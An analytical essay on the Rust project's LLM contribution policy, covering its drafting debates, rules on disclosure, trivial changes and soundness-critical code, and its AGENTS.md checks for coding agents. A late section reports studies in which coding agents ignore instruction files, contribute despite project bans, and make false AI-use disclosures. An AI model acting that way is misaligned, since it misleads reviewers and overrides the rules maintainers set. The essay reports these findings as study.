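Nelson also rejected some suggestions. Triplett wanted to call the policy "interim", hoping this would appeal to people who wanted stricter rules and people who wanted looser ones. Nelson refused to promise a replacement and was happy for the policy to be semi-permanent. Members also argued about how hard the policy should be to amend.

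davidtwco persuaded Nelson to explain the basis of the rules. Without an explanation, one reader might take them as a compromise on a moral ban and another as practical limits on a permitted tool, and the two would then disagree about every future amendment. Nelson added a statement of principles adapted from an earlier text by nikomatsakis. The earlier text had said that there was "not yet" a full consensus on AI in the project. The policy says that there is no consensus and "likely never will be".

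### The alternatives Nelson rejected

Nelson's first draft gave reasons for rejecting three alternatives. By 19 May jyn514's pull request listed six.

Having no policy would have saved a great deal of effort and avoided both banning legitimate uses and appearing to approve of LLMs. But Nelson expected it to increase distrust, leave moderators to deal with each PR separately, and give no guidance to people who wanted to use an LLM responsibly. This argument depends partly on how many such PRs there were. Nelson wrote of a "deluge", whereas petrochenkov, a compiler reviewer, said the number was not large and that handling them case by case would be fine.

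A total ban seemed unlikely to win agreement. clarfonthey claimed that a majority of members would vote for one, but nobody had held a vote. Nelson believed that attempting a ban would drive many people out of the project, while oli-obk had warned in February that accepting AI would drive away existing and potential contributors, but no figures supported either prediction.

Nelson also considered removing the exception for trivial changes, which would have made the rules simpler. But a contributor might ask an LLM how some code works and get an answer that includes, unasked, the only sensible one-line fix. Without the exception, the contributor would have to abandon the PR, start again or tell a "white lie" about where the line came from.

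A more permissive policy could have allowed any "responsible and appropriate" use. Supporters usually take this to mean that authors check their own work and reviewers judge it like any other change. Nelson objected that this ignores the social and reputational harm of work that "feels" LLM-generated. It would also give people a vague phrase to argue about every time a moderator closed a PR. The second objection is stronger because the first depends on impressions that reviewers can easily get wrong.

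Separate standards for project members would have made moderation much easier and allowed more experiments. Nelson rejected them because they would reinforce existing power structures, widen the gap between authors and reviewers, and seem unfriendly to newcomers. The May draft still said that new contributors should expect closer scrutiny because reviewers did not yet trust them, and Triplett asked for a sentence making clear that the same rules applied to everyone.

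The remaining alternative was a single policy for the whole project. Contributors would have had only one set of rules to learn, but Nelson thought it almost impossible to get everyone to agree. Teams also have different needs. The compiler, for instance, needs a much higher standard of correctness than Clippy, the tool that suggests improvements to Rust code.

### Why "everyone kinda dislikes" the result

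Nelson does not think every rule in the policy is wholly good, and describes it as a policy that "everyone kinda dislikes". The approval procedure made such an outcome likely. Any designated reviewer could block the text by raising a concern, so neither a ban nor a permissive policy could pass if the other side objected. If the two sides blocked each other, the project would keep its existing inconsistent moderation, which hardly anyone defended.

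In the instructions to reviewers, Nelson encouraged them to settle for a tolerable policy, asking whether they could live with the disruption to their work and whether it was worth blocking the policy over. petrochenkov approved the policy and said that a wide range of policies would have been acceptable. clarfonthey, who had written a stricter RFC and was not a designated reviewer, supported it because any guidance was better than confusion. apiraino, a moderator, told a critic that the aim was to make everyone "a bit unhappy" but willing to accept a compromise.

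Compromise also made the text more complicated. Jieyou Xu had praised the first version for not being a wall of text. A month later, it had gained so many exceptions and conditions that nikomatsakis found it bewildering and expected readers to feel overwhelmed. nikomatsakis would have reduced it to three points: private use is fine, posting LLM output is not, and anyone who wants to submit LLM-created code can join an experimental programme with a willing reviewer.

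Several members said they were happy with the drafts, so "everyone" is an exaggeration. One Rust user called the outcome "a solid transient optimum" in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the announcement's discussion thread. Nelson finds the discontent somewhat useful because it pushes the project to improve how it makes decisions. Manishearth had already called 40-checkbox decisions unworkable and wanted a small, trusted group to gather views and decide.

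The sign-offs show that most reviewers on the ratifying teams could tolerate the policy, but they don't show what the rest of the project wanted. nikomatsakis, who had no vote, did not feel represented. nikomatsakis had planned a survey of members and consulted experts on how to avoid leading questions, but never finished the survey.

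## What may contributors use an LLM for, and when does text count as AI-written?

Under the policy's main guideline, contributors may use an LLM to answer questions, analyse, distil, refine, check, suggest and review, but "not to create." The detailed rules classify particular uses as allowed, banned, or allowed with disclosure. For unlisted uses, the policy offers some rough tests. Personal use is probably fine, but showing LLM output to people who did not ask for it probably is not. Anyone who relies on LLM output for a decision that affects others has to disclose it.

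A second maxim, that LLMs work best as a tool to write "better, not faster", was harder to agree on. In comments on an early draft in the Rust Project's pull request, kobzol did not understand what it meant and preferred the reverse, that people can use an LLM to speed up work they already know how to do, but not to do work they don't understand. Triplett wanted to drop it, expecting both critics and enthusiasts to dispute it. Nelson kept it as general advice.

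### Private use

Contributors do not have to disclose LLM use if only they see the output. They can ask an LLM how part of the compiler works, or have it summarise a long discussion, criticise their code or prose, or write small tools for their own use. They may not post the summary, even if others would find it useful.

Contributors can also ask an LLM for several solutions to an issue, learn from them, and then write their own from scratch in their own style.

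The policy makes one exception for code that other people can see. An author may open a PR containing LLM-created code for a crater run or performance test if the title or labels mark it as an experiment that needs no review. The final text strongly recommends disclosure for these PRs but requires it only once the author removes the experimental marking. Triplett's worry about people building on abandoned drafts therefore still applies.

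### Comments, documentation and diagnostics

The ban on LLM-created comments covers everything posted from a personal account, including issue text and PR descriptions. It also covers audio and video that an LLM created or scripted. The Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, a chapter of the dev guide, extends the ban to commit messages. An LLM may privately review any of these, but the author has to write them.

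Documentation includes doc-comments (the text above a function that rustdoc turns into reference pages) and safety comments, which explain why `unsafe` code is correct. It also includes ordinary source comments several paragraphs long. A one-line note inside a function seems to fall outside the ban.

The ban also covers the wording of diagnostics, though under the experiment an LLM may help with the logic behind them. The Rust Project's *Agent instructions*, a repository file that coding agents read before starting work, gives the example of a parser fix that changes an error message. The agent must stop before it edits the message. Once the user has written the new wording, the agent may run the tool that copies it into the tests' expected output. The agent may explain what a message needs to convey, but may not suggest wording that the user could paste in.

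### Rules for teams

Teams may not adopt a policy or process that people need an LLM to carry out. For instance, an `AGENTS.md` file, the usual place for instructions to coding agents, may not be the only place where a team explains where its tests are. The team must document this for people first, and the agents' version may only summarise that documentation. The aim is to keep Rust open to contributors who avoid LLMs and to stop it becoming "pay-to-play". The repository's own agent file repeats the rule by requiring an agent to find the human documentation, or ask the user to write it, before adding guidance on a process.

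A team also may not treat an LLM's review as enough to merge or reject a change. It can decide that some code needs no review, or that at least one person must review it, but it cannot count an LLM as that person. Although an LLM's review is presumably better than none, its approval could give the impression that somebody has checked the code, whereas a team that merges code without review at least knows that nobody has. Authors must also review their own code before posting it and after every change, regardless of any LLM review.

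### Translation

In the announcement, Nelson welcomes messages in the writer's native language and does not ask for an English version. Contributors must disclose machine translation, even from an ordinary service such as Google Translate. They may post only the translation, but the policy discourages this because the translation may introduce errors, and readers who know the original language would have no original to check it against. Posting both versions is always acceptable.

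rust-analyzer, the Rust project's tool for code editors, has similar advice in its own rules. The Rust Project's *AI POLICY* for that tool recommends writing in one's native language and putting the AI translation in a quote block. It also accepts AI editing of comments by non-native speakers, as long as the result reflects their own voice and ideas.

### Trivial changes

A change is trivial if there is no other way to write it, or if the alternatives are nearly identical. The policy's examples are typo fixes, links in Markdown (a simple formatting notation), replacing a word with a synonym, and type signatures for a trait implementation. A trait is an interface that a type can implement, such as `Iterator`. Suppose somebody wants to step through a countdown:

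```rust
impl Iterator for Countdown {
    type Item = u32;

    fn next(&mut self) -> Option<u32> {
        // decide here what comes next
    }
}
```

The `Iterator` trait fixes the name, parameters, and form of the result of `next`. About the only choice left in the signature is whether to write `u32` or the equivalent `Self::Item`, so it makes no practical difference whether an LLM wrote it. The function's body does involve decisions, such as whether the countdown includes zero.

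A long change can still be trivial. In the Rust Project's review thread, clarfonthey mentioned the standard code that makes `Iterator` work through a reference, which is a "massive wall of text" but takes hardly any thought to write.

Authors have to disclose trivial changes, and the policy advises caution about PRs that contain only trivial changes. Nelson's first draft did not allow such PRs, until jackh726 pointed out that the project accepts them all the time, for instance to rename something confusing.

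The agent instructions are stricter than the policy. An agent may not make even a trivial change until the user has named another person who agreed in advance to review it. The policy imposes this condition only under the experiment. The instructions may restrict agents more than the policy restricts people, but they may not create new duties for people.

### Bug hunting

Contributors may use an LLM to look for bugs, both in existing code and in other people's unmerged PRs, if they personally verify each bug and disclose how they found it. The policy refers them to the project's guidelines for fuzzers, which are programs that test software with many automatically generated inputs. Those guidelines are relevant because both fuzzers and LLMs can produce findings faster than maintainers can examine them. Nelson adds that reporters must mark any part of the report that an LLM generated.

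### Review bots

The first draft's rules for review bots puzzled kennytm, who read it in April, because the repository had no such bots. Other members explained that anyone could have GitHub's Copilot review a Rust PR, and that some people did so unintentionally because GitHub switched the feature on for them. They added that the project could not turn it off for a single repository. The moderator, apiraino, called it rude to trigger these reviews without asking.

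Under the final policy, a maintainer must approve a review bot once but doesn't have to approve each of its reviews. The bot needs its own GitHub account, clearly marked as an LLM, and users must be able to block it. This excludes some GitHub apps whose comments look like a user's but can't be blocked. People may not post an LLM's review word for word from their own account unless they quote it and add their own interpretation.

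A bot's comments cannot block a PR. If a reviewer agrees with one and wants the author to act on it, the reviewer has to say so and take responsibility for the analysis. The first draft let reviewers demand an answer to every bot comment, even if the answer was only that the bot was wrong. One commenter objected to this provision, saying that whoever triggered the bot should pick out the useful comments, and the final text omits it.

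The same commenter wanted PR authors to be able to refuse a bot review, and said they would probably close their PR and never contribute again if they received one. kennytm replied that a maintainer's approval of a bot would be public, so contributors could know about it beforehand. The policy does not require the PR author's consent to a bot review.

The Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs* recommends linters, programs that check code against fixed rules, over searching each PR with an LLM. For example, if a reviewer keeps looking for direct calls to `Command::new` that bypass the project's wrapper, the guide suggests having an LLM configure the linter Clippy to reject them. This costs less, and people who do not use LLMs can run the check too. The guide also warns that LLMs sometimes favour output from the same model, so the model that wrote a change should not be its only reviewer.

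### What "originally created" means

The policy counts text as "originally created by an LLM" if an LLM generated it, no matter how much a person then edited it. Nelson's reason is that the text's origin sets its initial style, which is very hard to change afterwards.

Triplett suggested defining the phrase this way only for the policy, so that nobody had to accept it as generally true, but the final text keeps the general statement. xtqqczze persuaded Nelson to replace "authored" with "created", then wanted "generated" because "created" still implied that an LLM's output could be a creative work, but Nelson kept "created".

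### The Colour of bits

The policy cites *What Colour are your bits?* (2004), an essay about copyright, for the reasoning behind its definition. The essay describes a friend who made an MP3 of John Cage's *4'33"*, a composition in which the performers play nothing. The friend had a software synthesiser play another piece of the right length at zero volume, then compressed the result. Compressing a file of zeros would have produced an identical MP3, but the friend maintained, partly as a joke, that only the synthesised version was a recording of Cage's piece.

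*What Colour are your bits?* uses "Colour" for this kind of difference, which depends on where the data came from and can't be detected by examining the data. Computer scientists treat two identical files as the same file, but lawyers often need to know the source. Similarly, a writer who copies somebody else's sentence needs to put it in quotation marks, but does nothing wrong by happening to write the same sentence independently.

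"Originally created by an LLM" is a Colour in this sense. A label such as "written by a person" does not make the Colour detectable, because the label is only more data that anyone can add or remove.

### The threshold of originality

The exception for trivial changes draws on the threshold of originality, the minimum creativity a work needs for copyright protection. Correcting "recieve" to "receive", for example, involves no creative choice. The first draft exempted LLM changes that fell below this threshold.

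xtqqczze thought this could exempt everything. Copyright protects human creativity, so on xtqqczze's reading an LLM's output never reaches the threshold, and a thousand-line change would count as trivial simply because an LLM wrote it. clarfonthey, who had first defended the term, found this argument compelling. traviscross had a more practical objection, that contributors should not have to make a "quasi-legal determination" before accepting a suggestion from their editor. The final policy defines triviality by whether there is another way to write the change, and mentions the threshold only as background.

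It also mentions *Google v. Oracle*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 2021 that Google's copying of Java declarations was fair use. A declaration, like the line containing `next` above, gives a function's name and the kinds of value it takes and returns. A program that has to work with existing code must match it. The parallel is loose because fair use permits some copying of protected work, and the court did not decide whether copyright protected the declarations.

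GCC, another widely used compiler, applies the copyright test directly. According to a Russian news report, *Проект GCC отказался принимать значимые фрагменты кода, созданные нейросетями* (2026), GCC rejects "legally significant" changes that contain or derive from LLM output, even after a person edits them. It makes exceptions for small changes and, unlike Rust, for substantial test cases. The report infers that GCC's developers worry mainly about whether they can lawfully distribute the code. Rust's definition has a similar effect, but Nelson justifies it by style and kept the copyright status of LLM output out of the discussion.

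### Applying the definition

Some common situations come out as follows:

| Situation | LLM-created? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM drafts a comment and the author rewrites it line by line | Yes | The author may not post it |
| The author studies several LLM solutions and writes a new one from scratch | No | No disclosure needed |
| An editor's LLM completes a type signature | Yes, but trivial | Allowed with disclosure |
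| An editor's LLM completes a whole function | Usually yes, and not trivial | Eligible only under the experiment |
| An LLM corrects misheard words in dictation | The policy does not mention it | Probably allowed without disclosure |
| A comment quotes a passage from an LLM | Only the passage | Allowed if the author marks it and the comment makes sense without it |
| A reporter writes a bug report in Portuguese and machine-translates it | Covered by the translation rule | Allowed with disclosure, preferably with the original |

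The first two situations can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an LLM proposes the same fix to two contributors. One pastes it into a file and changes every line until none of the original wording remains. The other reads it, closes the window and writes a fix that happens to have the same structure. Only the first fix is LLM-created, although the second may owe more to the LLM. traviscross suggested stating that text stops being LLM-created only if it is deleted entirely. Nelson did not use that wording, but the definition has the same effect.

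The policy is less clear when a person writes the first draft and an LLM improves it. The guideline lets contributors use an LLM to "refine", and if what matters is who wrote the text first, the improved draft should still count as the person's work. But the agent instructions forbid an LLM to "generate or rewrite" comments and PR descriptions. The safest reading is that an LLM may point out an unclear sentence, but the author has to fix it.

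An author who quotes an LLM has to contribute something of their own. A comment consisting of "Claude's analysis:" and three quoted paragraphs would fail, because a reader who skips the quotation is left with nothing. rust-analyzer's rules are more specific. They require the author to explain why the passage matters and not to quote at length.

The translation rule covers translating a person's own words. If the Portuguese-speaking reporter gave an LLM two lines of notes and asked for a full bug report in English, the LLM would supply much of the content, so the report would fall under the ban on LLM-created issues.

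### Dictation and sore wrists

In the announcement's discussion thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a participant with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked about two uses of LLMs that save typing. One was dictation software that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. The other was "smarter tab complete", where the editor suggests the next few words and the programmer accepts them with one key.

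One participant replied that the policy did not mention dictation, and that they would consider it allowed without disclosure. Another distinguished transcribing from interpreting. If a person dictates "foo bar", the software may work out from context whether to type `foo_bar` or `FooBar`. If it substitutes a different variable because that is probably what the person meant, it is closer to writing the code.

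Completions are a harder case because the policy explicitly treats them like text from a chat window. Most are trivial, so contributors may use them but have to disclose them. The person who replied called this requirement "probably overboard" and was open to relaxing it.

The objection seems right. A programmer who accepts completions all day would have to add a disclosure to almost every PR, while a colleague who typed the same characters would not. Reviewers would learn very little from these disclosures, and the people most affected would include some who use completions because typing hurts them.

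Exempting all completion would go too far, however. Participants said Copilot's suggestions ranged from typo fixes to whole blocks and edits across several functions, and one found the larger blocks sometimes almost right but subtly wrong. Even the participant with the wrist injury had seen completion produce an obscure command they could not have written. It would be better to drop the disclosure requirement for trivial changes, whichever tool suggests them. Even the strict RFC 3959, *Project-wide LLM policy* (clarfonthey, 2026), proposed this.

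That would help people who know what they want to write but find typing painful, but not those who rely on an LLM to do more of the programming. ahicks92, a blind former contributor to the compiler, argued against RFC 3959 that LLMs had enabled a friend with no coding knowledge to make games accessible to blind players, and had made it feasible to keep ahicks92's own accessibility project working with a new version of the game Factorio. Contributors who rely on LLMs in this way would have to use the experiment in rust-lang/rust, since the policy has no separate exception for disability.

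### Can identical text be both allowed and banned?

Under this definition, two people could post the same paragraph and only one of them would have broken the rules. *AI disclosures provide no value* (seanmonstar, 2026) takes the opposite view: "I don't care, if I can't tell the difference". seanmonstar, who writes about Rust and open source, would merge generated code if it had value, and trusts people based on their previous good work.

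Two people, one using an LLM and one not, may well write the same one-line fix because there is only one sensible way to write it. They are very unlikely to write the same three-paragraph explanation. The exception for trivial changes therefore covers most realistic cases of identical text, since it allows both versions of the fix. The remaining difference is that only the person who used an LLM has to disclose it, which is another reason to drop that requirement.

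Judging a text by its history can also be reasonable when nobody can directly check what matters. *What Colour are your bits?* gives the example of a computer with a virus. Whether a file is infected depends only on its contents, but the user can't trust the infected machine to check them, so they reinstall the system from the original disks and discard files that may have been fine. Rust's reviewers have a similar problem because they want to know whether an author understands and means a comment, and they can no longer tell from the text. seanmonstar's alternative relies on the person's history instead, which a newcomer doesn't have.

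A rule of this kind will ban some harmless work. For example, someone who has rewritten every sentence of an LLM's draft may understand the text as well as if they had written it from scratch. jyn514 accepts this overreach in the pull request, preferring to ban too much so that the policy is easy to understand and moderate.

Nelson's argument from style is weaker. If the problem with LLM text is its style, a rewrite that removes the style should solve it, and the policy gives no evidence that people cannot do this. The policy also warns that style is not evidence of LLM use, because some people naturally write similarly. The definition is easier to defend as a way of making contributors think through what they post, although it cannot guarantee that they do.

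## When can AI-written code be merged?

Under the experiment, LLM-created code must be "pre-arranged, non-critical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed". The policy defines each of these terms. The code's author must also disclose the LLM's part in it.

Two invented PRs, both from newcomers who use a coding agent, illustrate the conditions. Ana wants to fix tidy, an internal tool that checks the repository's files for problems such as overlong lines. Ben wants to change the trait system, the part of rustc that works out which types implement which traits.

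### Ana's fix to tidy

Suppose tidy measures the length of a line in bytes. Many accented letters take up two bytes, so tidy rejects a comment full of Polish names although it has fewer than the permitted 100 characters. Ana's agent proposes this change:

```rust
// before
if line.len() > 100 {

// after
if line.chars().count() > 100 {
```

The change is tiny, but it is not trivial in the policy's sense because there is another reasonable way to write it, and someone has to choose between them. Instead, tidy could measure the line's width on screen, where a Chinese character usually takes up twice as much room as a Latin letter.

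Before Ana opens a PR, she must have a "pre-arranged" reviewer, meaning someone who is willing to look at LLM-created code and who must then review the PR. She may start work before finding a reviewer, and the policy suggests that she put any such early work in her own copy of the repository and post a link on Zulip. She could also open the PR without one by using the command `r? @ghost`, which assigns it to a placeholder account, but the policy discourages this. The exemption for purely experimental PRs would let her open a PR without a reviewer to run a crater or performance test, but she would still need a reviewer before asking anyone to merge it.

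If Ana doesn't know whom to ask, the dev guide directs her to the Zulip channel `#llm-mentoring`. According to the Rust Project's guide for authors, her first message should describe her relevant experience and the problem she wants to work on. It may also include her ideas for a solution and how she expects to test it. Ana can therefore ask whether tidy should count characters or screen width before spending time on either. In an ordinary PR, the reviewer might raise that question only after she finished the code.

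The PR should also meet the "non-critical" condition, which protects soundness, because the policy names tidy as a tool that is probably safe to change. If Ana's fix is wrong, tidy will accept an overlong line or reject a good one, but no compiled Rust program will behave differently.

The policy requires AI-written code to meet at least the same quality standard as other code. The guide calls for the smallest change that fixes the problem, without unrelated cleanups. It also advises against compatibility layers for older internal code, because the compiler's internal interfaces can change freely.

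The testing condition is stricter than for handwritten code, on the grounds that LLMs make tests easier to write. Ana must test every edge case she or the reviewer can think of. These would include lines of exactly 100 and 101 characters, and perhaps a line with an accented letter stored as a letter followed by a separate accent mark. Rust's `chars` counts that as two characters, so the fix still overcounts some lines, and Ana and the reviewer must decide whether this matters. At least one test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. If that part of tidy had no test suite, Ana would have to write one or close the PR, however hard the tests were to write.

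Finally, "well-reviewed" means that both Ana and the reviewer commit to understanding the code fully. The guide suggests questions she can ask herself, such as what causes the bug, what other fixes are possible, and what she is still unsure about. It encourages authors to admit uncertainty, since reviewers would rather help than work backwards from a wrong guess. She should also reread the whole change, because the reviewer will see her code but not her conversation with the agent.

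Ana writes the PR description and the disclosure herself. The disclosure should explain what she used the LLM for, especially whether it came up with the idea or only implemented it. "I found the bug and chose to count characters; an LLM wrote the change and most of the tests" would be enough. The guide gives the automatic line "Generated with Claude Code" as a bad example. That line names the tool, which reviewers don't care about, and leaves out what the tool did.

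The reviewer adds the label `ai-assisted`, and the PR appears in a private Zulip channel open to every member of the rust-lang organisation on GitHub. Members can discuss whether the PR meets the conditions there, but technical discussion must be public, and speculation about the author's effort or intent is off topic. The channel exists to collect information about the experiment and is not another approval step. The reviewer can then approve the PR in the usual way, unless the circuit breaker has suspended merges of LLM-created code.

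Ana's PR needs a reviewer who is willing to review it and knows the relevant code well. The Rust Project's guide for reviewers tells them not to merge code in an area they don't know well, even if the area's maintainer refuses to review LLM PRs. If everyone who understands a component refuses, LLM-created code cannot get into it.

### Ben's change to the trait system

Ben has found a valid program that rustc rejects because it fails to recognise that a type implements a trait. His agent proposes relaxing one of the conditions the compiler checks. This looks harmless, since the program really is valid. But the compiler also relies on traits to keep programs safe. The trait `Send`, for example, marks types that a program can safely hand to another thread, and the compiler has to reject this fragment because `Rc` is not `Send`:

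```rust
let a = Rc::new(String::from("hello"));
let b = Rc::clone(&a);
thread::spawn(move || {
    let c = Rc::clone(&b);
});
let d = Rc::clone(&a);
```

`Rc` counts how many owners a value has and frees the value when the count reaches zero. If two threads add an owner at the same moment, one addition can get lost. The count is then too low, and the program may free the value while something is still using it. Suppose Ben's relaxed condition led rustc to conclude, for some unusual combination of types, that a type containing an `Rc` was `Send`. The compiler would accept a program with this fault even though it contained no `unsafe` code. Ben's test would still pass, because it only checks that his valid program now compiles.

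The policy lists the trait system among the areas where LLM-created changes are probably not acceptable. It also lists the code that builds MIR, a simplified form into which rustc converts each program, and the query system, which organises the compiler's computations and reuses earlier results. Ben's PR would not be eligible even with a willing reviewer and thorough tests. The reviewers' guide requires the reviewer to close it, but they may ask him to redo the work without LLM-created code. Ben can still have an LLM explain the trait system, suggest approaches and criticise his attempt.

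It is not always clear which code affects soundness. The guide notes that almost all of the compiler does, but that much of the repository is not the compiler. For doubtful cases, it advises reviewers to keep LLM-generated code out of "parts of the compiler where wrong code does not look wrong". Anyone who runs tidy on the right line can see if Ana's fix miscounts, but if Ben's fix leaves out a necessary condition, the result is a slightly shorter function that reads well. This test is particularly useful for LLM-generated code because, as the policy warns, LLMs are very good at producing code that looks plausible.

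The guide is less helpful for the standard library, which it lists as outside the compiler. The library contains a lot of `unsafe` code, where a wrong length or index can corrupt memory in programs whose own code is entirely safe. The policy's definition covers this risk because it is based on whether a PR might damage soundness, wherever the code is. Reviewers should apply that definition to the library instead of assuming that code outside the compiler is safe.

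### Who may submit soundness-critical code?

The policy exempts members of the rust-lang organisation from the "non-critical" condition because the project trusts authors and reviewers to judge for themselves, but it strongly discourages them from using the exemption. PRs written before the policy took effect are also exempt. The other documents describe the exemption differently. Nelson's announcement limits it to authors who are already domain experts, without mentioning membership. The reviewers' guide requires both membership and experience in the domain. `AGENTS.md`, the repository's instructions for coding agents, forbids agents from implementing critical code for anyone.

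These differences affect people who have only one of the two qualifications:

| Author of a soundness-critical LLM change | Policy | Announcement | Reviewers' guide | May an agent write it under `AGENTS.md`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | No |
| Trait-system expert from outside the organisation | Not allowed | Allowed, discouraged | Not allowed | No |
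| Member who has only worked on rustdoc | Allowed, discouraged | Not allowed | Not allowed | No |
| Member who is a trait-system expert | Allowed, discouraged | Allowed, discouraged | Allowed | No |

Nelson writes that the official policy remains canonical, so the outside expert has to write the code by hand. The rustdoc member's position is less clear, because the policy lifts the condition for them but the guide instructs the reviewer to close the PR. In practice the member cannot insist on a review, because nobody has to review an LLM-created PR.

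The guide's version makes the most sense. The danger is that an author will overlook a mistake that looks correct, and someone who has spent years on documentation tools is not much more likely than Ben to notice one in the trait system. The policy's exception also fits poorly with jyn514's decision, in the pull request, to reject separate standards for members. Requiring experience as well as membership would at least tie the exception to an author's ability to catch mistakes.

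### The instructions for coding agents

Rust's `AGENTS.md`, as of 30 August 2026, turns the policy into a series of checks. If a check shows that work is banned, the agent must stop, explain why, and tell the user where to go instead. It may not offer the same work as a "draft" or a template.

With Ana's and Ben's requests, the checks in the Rust Project's agent instructions would run as follows:

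1. The agent finds out who maintains the code. The repository's own developers maintain both tidy and the trait system, so it continues. If Ana had reported a bug in Cargo, Rust's package manager, the agent would have sent her to Cargo's repository without investigating.
2. It checks whether the change requires text that a person must write. If Ana wanted to reword the error message as well, the agent would stop and leave the wording to her.
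3. It asks for the name of a reviewer who has agreed in advance. "John Doe is reviewing this" is enough, but a general assurance that somebody has agreed is not.
4. It finds or writes a test that exposes the bug, runs it, and waits for it to fail before editing any other code.
5. It states what the affected code controls and classifies the task as soundness-sensitive or not. Ana's agent can go ahead with the fix, but Ben's has to stop.
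6. After committing the change and before pushing it to GitHub, Ana's agent asks her to confirm that she understands the change, has tested it, and has personally reviewed all of it since the last edit. It also reminds her to disclose the LLM use, but may not write the disclosure for her.

The third check relies on the user's honesty, because the agent accepts the name without confirming it with the reviewer.

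The fourth check catches tests that would have passed even without the fix. It might also interrupt Ana's work. If the line-length check is inside a function that reads files from disk, her agent may need to move that code into a separate function to test it. Under the instructions, this counts as designing a test suite, so the agent has to ask her first.

Ben's agent has to complete the fourth check even if it recognises the soundness problem immediately. It leaves the failing test in place and reports the result before it stops. This gives Ben a small program that demonstrates the bug, which he can use when he writes the fix himself.

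The fifth check in the instructions classifies any code that computes or transforms types, constants, MIR, memory layout or generated machine code as soundness-sensitive. This applies however small the fix looks, and even if the original bug only caused a crash or, as in Ben's case, the rejection of a valid program. The agent must stop if it is uncertain. Even a member with the right experience would have to get the code some other way, such as from an ordinary chat window, to use the policy's exemption.

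The policy gives people more discretion than agents because an author and a reviewer can discuss how risky a change is, whereas an agent working alone might just produce a convincing argument that the change is safe. If the agent stops unnecessarily, somebody has to write the code by hand or ask in the mentoring channel. That is much less harmful than continuing when it should have stopped, because a reviewer may then receive unsound code that looks correct. Stricter rules for agents are therefore reasonable.

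However, `AGENTS.md` may not create obligations for people. Contributors who don't use agents have little reason to read it, so they wouldn't know about a duty that appeared only there. Ana has to find a reviewer because the policy requires it, and the agent only refuses to start until she has. If she finds the agent's extra checks tiresome, she can type the change herself, though that is a poor alternative for someone who finds typing painful.

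### Do agents follow such files?

The software around a model strongly emphasizes these instructions. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code places its instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, directly after the system prompt, with a notice that the model must follow it exactly. Codex puts `AGENTS.md` in a user message under a heading that identifies it as instructions. But both files are only text that the model reads, and neither prevents the agent from making a forbidden edit.

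*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa et al., 2026) compared instructions in such files with the code that agents then wrote in 268 repositories. The study could evaluate 2,053 instructions by generating scripts that checked whether each relevant commit followed them. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Average compliance was 49% for instructions about testing and 64% for instructions about how to write the code.

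The individual results are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, which makes scores of 0% and 100% more likely. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% scored at one extreme or the other. The researchers also checked 94 of the scripts by hand and found that only 67 measured what they were supposed to. Agents probably do ignore a substantial share of instructions, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

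The study also leaves out most of what Rust's file covers, because it includes only instructions with visible effects in the finished files. A commit with a test in it doesn't show whether the agent saw the test fail before writing the fix, or whether it stopped to ask for a reviewer's name.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, come closer to Rust's situation. They gave four agents 106 real issues from 49 projects with rules on AI contributions. Some of the projects banned AI contributions altogether, but none of the agents refused to contribute to them in about 30 runs each. When the researchers copied the ban word for word into `AGENTS.md`, the agent using GPT-5.5 refused in three of 30 runs and the other three agents never refused. When the researchers told agents that they had broken the ban and asked them to correct this,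 Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in seven of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

The agents responded better to rules that required an extra step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 77% of runs when the disclosure rule was in `AGENTS.md`, and in 37% when it wasn't. Quoting the rule on running tests hardly helped, but after a single message pointing out that they hadn't run the tests, the agents ran them in at least 90% of cases. Some agents made false disclosures, naming the wrong company's model or ticking a box declaring that no AI was involved. This supports Rust's decision to make the author write the disclosure.

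These results suggest that `AGENTS.md` is a sensible place for Rust's rules, since the agents opened separate policy files in only 3.5% of the runs where the file did not load automatically. But several of Rust's most important instructions tell an agent to stop, and agents in the study were worst at following such rules. It may help that Rust's instructions are far more detailed than a quoted ban and give the agent something useful to do when it stops, such as explaining the code. Newer models may also help, but the study tested neither them nor instructions like Rust's. Yang and colleagues recommend that projects enforce bans outside the agent. In rust-lang/rust, a reviewer can do this by closing Ben's PR, but only if Ben has disclosed the LLM's part or the reviewer recognises it.

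### What if a newcomer knows no reviewer?

A bot assigns a reviewer to an ordinary PR, but anyone who submits an LLM-created PR has to find their own. If they put it in the normal queue, a reviewer may close it and tell them not to reopen it until a project member volunteers to review it. Newcomers are the least likely to know a project member, so the rule appears to favour people with connections.

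Anyone who doesn't know whom to ask for a review can post in the project's mentoring channel, but no one has to volunteer, and the policy sets no deadline for a reply. Newcomers who use an LLM also have fewer tasks to choose from. The authors' guide tells them not to use one on issues labelled `E-easy`, which are meant for beginners. They should ask before using one on issues labelled `E-mentor`, because the mentor may not want to work with generated code. The soundness rule also excludes much of the compiler, which leaves them mainly with tools like tidy and other code outside the compiler.

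The requirement is still reasonable. A reviewer can read Ana's message in a minute, while a finished PR might take hours, and she loses less if the answer is no. If nobody answers, she can write the fix by hand and have a reviewer assigned automatically. Someone who can't write the code without an LLM doesn't have that option, so they would be effectively excluded if nobody in the channel replied. The project could reduce this problem by ensuring that every request gets a reply, even if only a refusal.

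Experienced contributors have a different complaint about the `#llm-mentoring` channel. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a contributor with more than 100 PRs to the repository described asking for a review on Zulip and having the request moved there, which they found patronising because they did not need mentoring. Everyone must find a reviewer, but people who need only that should not have to use a channel named for those who need teaching. A more neutral name would avoid the insult without weakening the rule.

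### Is "ban" a fair description?

The Rust project has two versions of the form that authors fill in when they open a PR, one that asks for a written disclosure and one with boxes to tick. Both say that LLM contributions "are not banned, but are held to a higher standard". This is literally true for code, because Ana's fix can be merged. But it also suggests that any contribution will be accepted if it is good enough. Ben's will not be accepted however good it is, and neither will Ana's if no reviewer volunteers.

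Even a participant who defended the policy in the discussion thread described it as close to a ban. They asked the experienced contributor not to create code with LLMs while the project worked out whether and how to allow such contributions "again", and said the experiments were a way to refine the rules.

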